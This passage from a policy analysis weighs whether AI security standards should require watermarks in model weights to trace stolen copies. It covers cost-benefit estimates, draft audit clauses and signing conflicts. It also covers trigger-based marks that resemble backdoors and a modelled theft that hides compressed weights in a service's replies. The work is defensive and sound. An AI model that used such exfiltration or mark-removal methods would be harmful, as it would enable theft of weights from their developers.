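| Benefit of knowing (*B*) | $50 million | $500 million |
| Value per theft (*V*) | $26.6 million | $4.5 million |
| Chance of such a theft in a year | 5% | 1% |
| Value per year | $1.3 million | $45,000 |

The benefit figures assume that knowing the source of a leak lowers the chance of losing the next model by five percentage points. The assumed harm of losing that model is $1 billion if it leaks the same way and $10 billion if a hostile state gets it.

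The mark is worth only about a sixth as much after the state theft as after the public leak, even though the benefit is ten times as large. Almost all of the difference comes from *s*, which is 47 times higher for the public leak. The other two chances are similar in both columns, and the mark is more readable in the state's copy.

Better marks would therefore help much only in the case of the public leak. Raising *r* to 100% would add $6.7 million to the value of a mark after that leak, but only $500,000 after the state theft. Raising *s* for state thefts from 2% to 20% would make the mark ten times as valuable, but no marking scheme can do that, because *s* depends on spies and investigators.

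If staff, outside tests and record-keeping cost $500,000 a year, marking would pay for itself against leaks by customers' employees but not against theft by states. With the other assumed values unchanged, it would break even against states if losing the next model did about $110 billion of harm, and some people would put the harm that high. But harm that large would also make preventing theft more valuable, and prevention works whether or not a stolen copy ever surfaces.

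The formula leaves out deterrence, which would raise the result in the employee's case. It also omits the harm from false leads, which would lower it in both cases.

### Comparing the four options

The options differ mainly in which copies end up with a mark.

| Option | Copies held by customers, cloud companies and testers | Developer's own copies |
|---|---|---|
| Leave marking out | If the developer sees a commercial reason | Probably unmarked |
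| List it as optional | If the developer or a customer asks for it | If the developer chooses |
| Require it from SL3 | Marked at SL3 and above | Marked at SL3 and above |
| Require it for outside holders | Marked at every level | If the developer chooses |

Leaving marking out of the standard adds no expense and keeps it short. This is reasonable for a developer that never lets a copy of its weights leave one building. In other cases, it leaves the decision about marking to companies whose main interest is licence fees.

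An optional listing has good precedent. NIST published enhanced security requirements for government contractors in May 2026 and doesn't expect any agency to adopt all of them. Agencies choose requirements according to their needs and the risks, then write them into contracts. But incident response is an awkward place to list marking, because a team that opens that chapter after a theft will learn too late that it should have marked the copy before sending it out. The standard would also have to mention marking in its rules for making copies.

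The US defence department has already made some optional controls compulsory at one level. According to *Contractors Should Prepare as NIST Finalizes Enhanced Security Requirements*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, the department took them from an earlier version of NIST's list and required them at Level 3 of its certification scheme for contractors. An SL3 standard could do the same with marking. Because each of RAND's levels includes everything below it, the rule would also apply at SL4 and SL5, where a developer may have only a few well-guarded copies and face mostly thieves who never publish what they steal. But a developer at SL2 with 20 corporate customers would not have to mark anything.

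A rule for outside holders avoids that mismatch. It covers cases where the developer has many possible suspects and little control over the logs. The developer could put the rule into its contracts, as agencies do with NIST's enhanced requirements.

The main weakness of the outside-holders rule is that it leaves the developer's own copies unmarked. If a leaked copy had no readable mark, it might have come from the developer's servers, or from a customer whose mark the thief had removed. Marking internal copies too would sometimes show which. It would also stop the developer from treating every unmarked copy as proof that a customer had tampered with it. A sensible compromise is to require marks for outside holders and recommend them for a developer that keeps copies at several of its own sites.

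### A clause that an auditor could check

"The developer shall watermark its weights" would be a useless requirement. A company could put the same mark in every copy, lose the key and still comply. *ZK-Trace* treats proving ownership, identifying the recipient and surviving changes to the model as separate abilities, so a scheme that has one of them may lack the others. A better clause might read as follows:

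1. Before a copy of the weights goes to an outside holder, the developer embeds an identifier in the weights that no other holder's copy contains. This includes compressed copies and modified versions.
2. The developer records who holds each copy, where, and since when. It stores these records and the marking keys apart from the weights, and nobody can open or change them alone.
3. Before sending out any copies, the developer fixes the test for reading marks. It states how often the test would miss a marked copy, match an unrelated model or name the wrong holder.
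4. Outside specialists try to remove and forge the mark before the developer first relies on it, and again after any major change to the method.
5. The developer names the people who look for and test suspect copies, says where they look, and accepts files from governments and researchers.
6. After a confirmed match, the developer preserves its logs, contacts the holder and decides within a fixed time whether to suspend deliveries.

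**Unique marks.** The definition of traceability in *EmbTracker* (2026), a paper on jointly trained models, would suit the clause. Under it, a tracing test must identify whose copy leaked if the suspect model came from one of the marked copies, and return a negative answer if it didn't. An auditor should therefore run the test on unrelated models as well as marked ones. The words "in the weights" rule out watermarks that the developer's software adds to the model's replies.

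**Keys and records.** Some schemes require the developer to keep more than a key. Liu and colleagues read a mark by comparing the suspect model with the unmarked original, so the developer has to guard that copy too. It is the copy that a thief who knows about the marks would most want to steal. Brown and colleagues' mark can be read without the original, which suits a developer that wants to keep no unmarked copies.

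Liu and colleagues set the threshold for accepting a code before distribution and don't change it afterwards. An auditor should insist on this, because a developer that can adjust the threshold after a leak can choose one that implicates a convenient suspect. Liu and colleagues also count a model as marked if even one position of its code is readable, and report separately how often they identify the right customer. The clause should require the rate of correct identification, measured at the number of copies actually in circulation.

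Showing that a scheme has a low error rate takes many tests. Liu and colleagues read every symbol correctly in 50 marked copies of each model, but for any one model that result is compatible with an error in up to about 6% of copies, at 95% confidence. Showing by experiment that errors occur in fewer than one copy in 1,000 would take about 3,000 copies without a mistake. That is feasible with a scheme like theirs, because making another marked copy requires no further training. A mathematical guarantee could replace some of the tests, but only if its assumptions hold. The earlier scheme that *ZK-Trace* criticises for assuming perfect readings also lacks a limit on false accusations that holds however many thieves work together.

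The "motivated intruder" test in NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* is a good model for removal tests. In that test, someone takes supposedly anonymous data and tries to work out whom it describes. The organisation specifies how much inside knowledge, computing power, money, data and skill the tester has. For marks, the testers might receive three marked copies, a full description of the method but no keys, and a budget of $1 million. They would succeed if they made the mark unreadable or made it identify an innocent holder, while keeping, say, 95% of the model's performance.

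NIST warns that such a test can't prove that the protection is sufficient, and a mark's survival wouldn't prove it either, but a failure would be informative. RAND's SL3 already calls for an elite external team with substantial funding and access to the system's design and code, so the developer could also ask that team to try to remove the mark. The team should work on the developer's premises or on a less valuable model, since handing over three copies of a secret model would create the risk the standard is meant to reduce.

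**Checking and response.** The developer needs people to search public model collections, test suspicious services and receive any file an intelligence agency passes on. NIST's control on splitting up sensitive information gives an example of a response. If tainted data reveals a theft, the organisation might divide the information it still has among several systems. A developer might similarly withhold its next model from the affected partner, or give that partner only part of it.

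### Conflicts with signatures and integrity checks

A signature shows that nobody has changed a model's files since they were signed, and adding a mark changes those files. A developer who wants both must therefore add the mark before signing.

CoSAI recommends signing a model as early as possible and again when the developer publishes it, because a malicious insider could tamper with it in between. Marking has to happen between the two signings, so an insider who secretly altered the model could claim that the mark caused the difference. The developer can guard against this by making marking repeatable, so that the same original, key and copy number always produce an identical file. A second engineer can then mark the signed original again and check that the result matches the copy about to leave the developer.

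CoSAI's rule that a modified model needs its own signature would also apply to every marked copy. For ten copies, the developer would sign ten lists of hashes. If the mark changed only one file, the lists would otherwise match, so two customers who compared them would see which file contained the mark. Marking every file would hide the location, but every file in every copy would then have a different hash. The developer could instead keep each customer's list confidential, which works only if the customers don't cooperate with each other.

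CoSAI suggests that a single overall hash can serve as a short name for a model in other documents. Ten marked copies would have ten different hashes, so a safety test that referred to one wouldn't obviously apply to the others. The developer could fix this with a signed statement that each copy came from the same original through the same marking process. This would be tedious but manageable for ten copies, and a serious burden for a developer that gave thousands of servers freshly marked weights every week.

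RAND's SL3 also includes frequent comparisons of a system with an approved baseline, called a gold image. These check how the machines are configured, so marked weights would interfere only if the developer included the weight files in the comparison. Each site would then need its own reference hash.

The marking program is another risk, because it has to read and change the weights. At SL3, RAND wants any code with access to the weights to be simple and to offer attackers as few openings as possible. At SL5, Thiergart and colleagues would require the program to be tested and signed before it ran near the weights, and two people to authorise sensitive operations. A developer that bought a marking tool and ran it on its best model without these precautions could make theft more likely.

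### Marks that work like backdoors

Marks that rely on a secret prompt create a different problem. Liu and colleagues suggest triggers made of rare punctuation or invented words such as "zephyrquartz", which customers are very unlikely to type. Without the trigger, the marked model should behave almost exactly like the original.

Safety testers look for hidden behaviour of this kind. A tester who finds an odd reaction to a meaningless word may be unable to tell whether it is the owner's mark or something an attacker planted. The owner can't explain the reaction without revealing the trigger, and anyone who learns the trigger has a much better chance of removing the mark. If testers get used to ignoring such reactions, they may also ignore a real attack.

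Liu and colleagues' design limits the danger, because their trigger changes which parts of the model process a text and doesn't teach the model to obey a hidden command. They also train the additions so that they don't change ordinary replies. But a customer has to trust the developer on both points. An independent body could hold the triggers and check that they do nothing harmful.

A security standard could use a simpler clause that accepts marks the developer reads directly from the weights, like Brown and colleagues', and allows secret triggers only where the developer expects thieves to sell access. Direct marks don't require any unusual behaviour from the model, and they are enough for public leaks, where marking has the most value according to the calculation above.

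### False assurance and lost attention

The most serious objection to a marking rule is that it could make a developer look safer than it is. A regulator who reads "All copies carry forensic watermarks" in a safety report might give the watermarks the same weight as an isolated network, even though they wouldn't make it any harder for a state intelligence service to take the weights.

Finding no marked copies could also falsely reassure the developer. Suppose it thinks there is a 10% chance that a state has stolen its model, then searches for a year and finds none. With the chances assumed above, the search would have found a stolen copy only 1.8% of the time, so the developer should lower its estimate from 10% to about 9.8%.

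The rule could also draw attention away from better measures. Brown and colleagues model a theft over a network in which an intruder controls 200,000 accounts on a text service and hides compressed weights in the replies. The developer has a 0.1% chance of noticing each day. At 32-fold compression, the theft takes about 188 days and succeeds 83% of the time. Better monitoring that raised the daily chance of detection to 1% would cut the success rate to 15%. A watermark might deter some thieves from trying, but it would leave the success rate of an attempt at 83%. Brown and colleagues favour watermarks, but they also call strict limits on uploads one of the most straightforward and effective defences.

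Supporters of marking can reply that developers don't have to choose between marks and preventive measures, because embedding a mark costs so little. Even if each layer of a much larger model took a thousand times as long to mark as the one Brown and colleagues marked, a single chip could mark 100 layers in less than three hours. Leaving out marks therefore wouldn't free up enough money for any serious preventive measure.

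This is a good answer to complaints about computing costs, but the security team's time is scarcer. A large developer with dozens of partners can probably spare that time, but a small one that is still securing its logs probably can't.

A standard can reduce both problems by stating that marking never counts towards a requirement to prevent or detect theft. A developer that used marks in place of limits on outgoing data would then get no credit for them at SL3. The standard could also let a small developer postpone marking until it has working logs and a complete list of its copies. It could require any public claim about marks to name the thieves they are meant to help with, such as a customer's employee who posts the file, and to say that marks are little help against a state that keeps the file secret.
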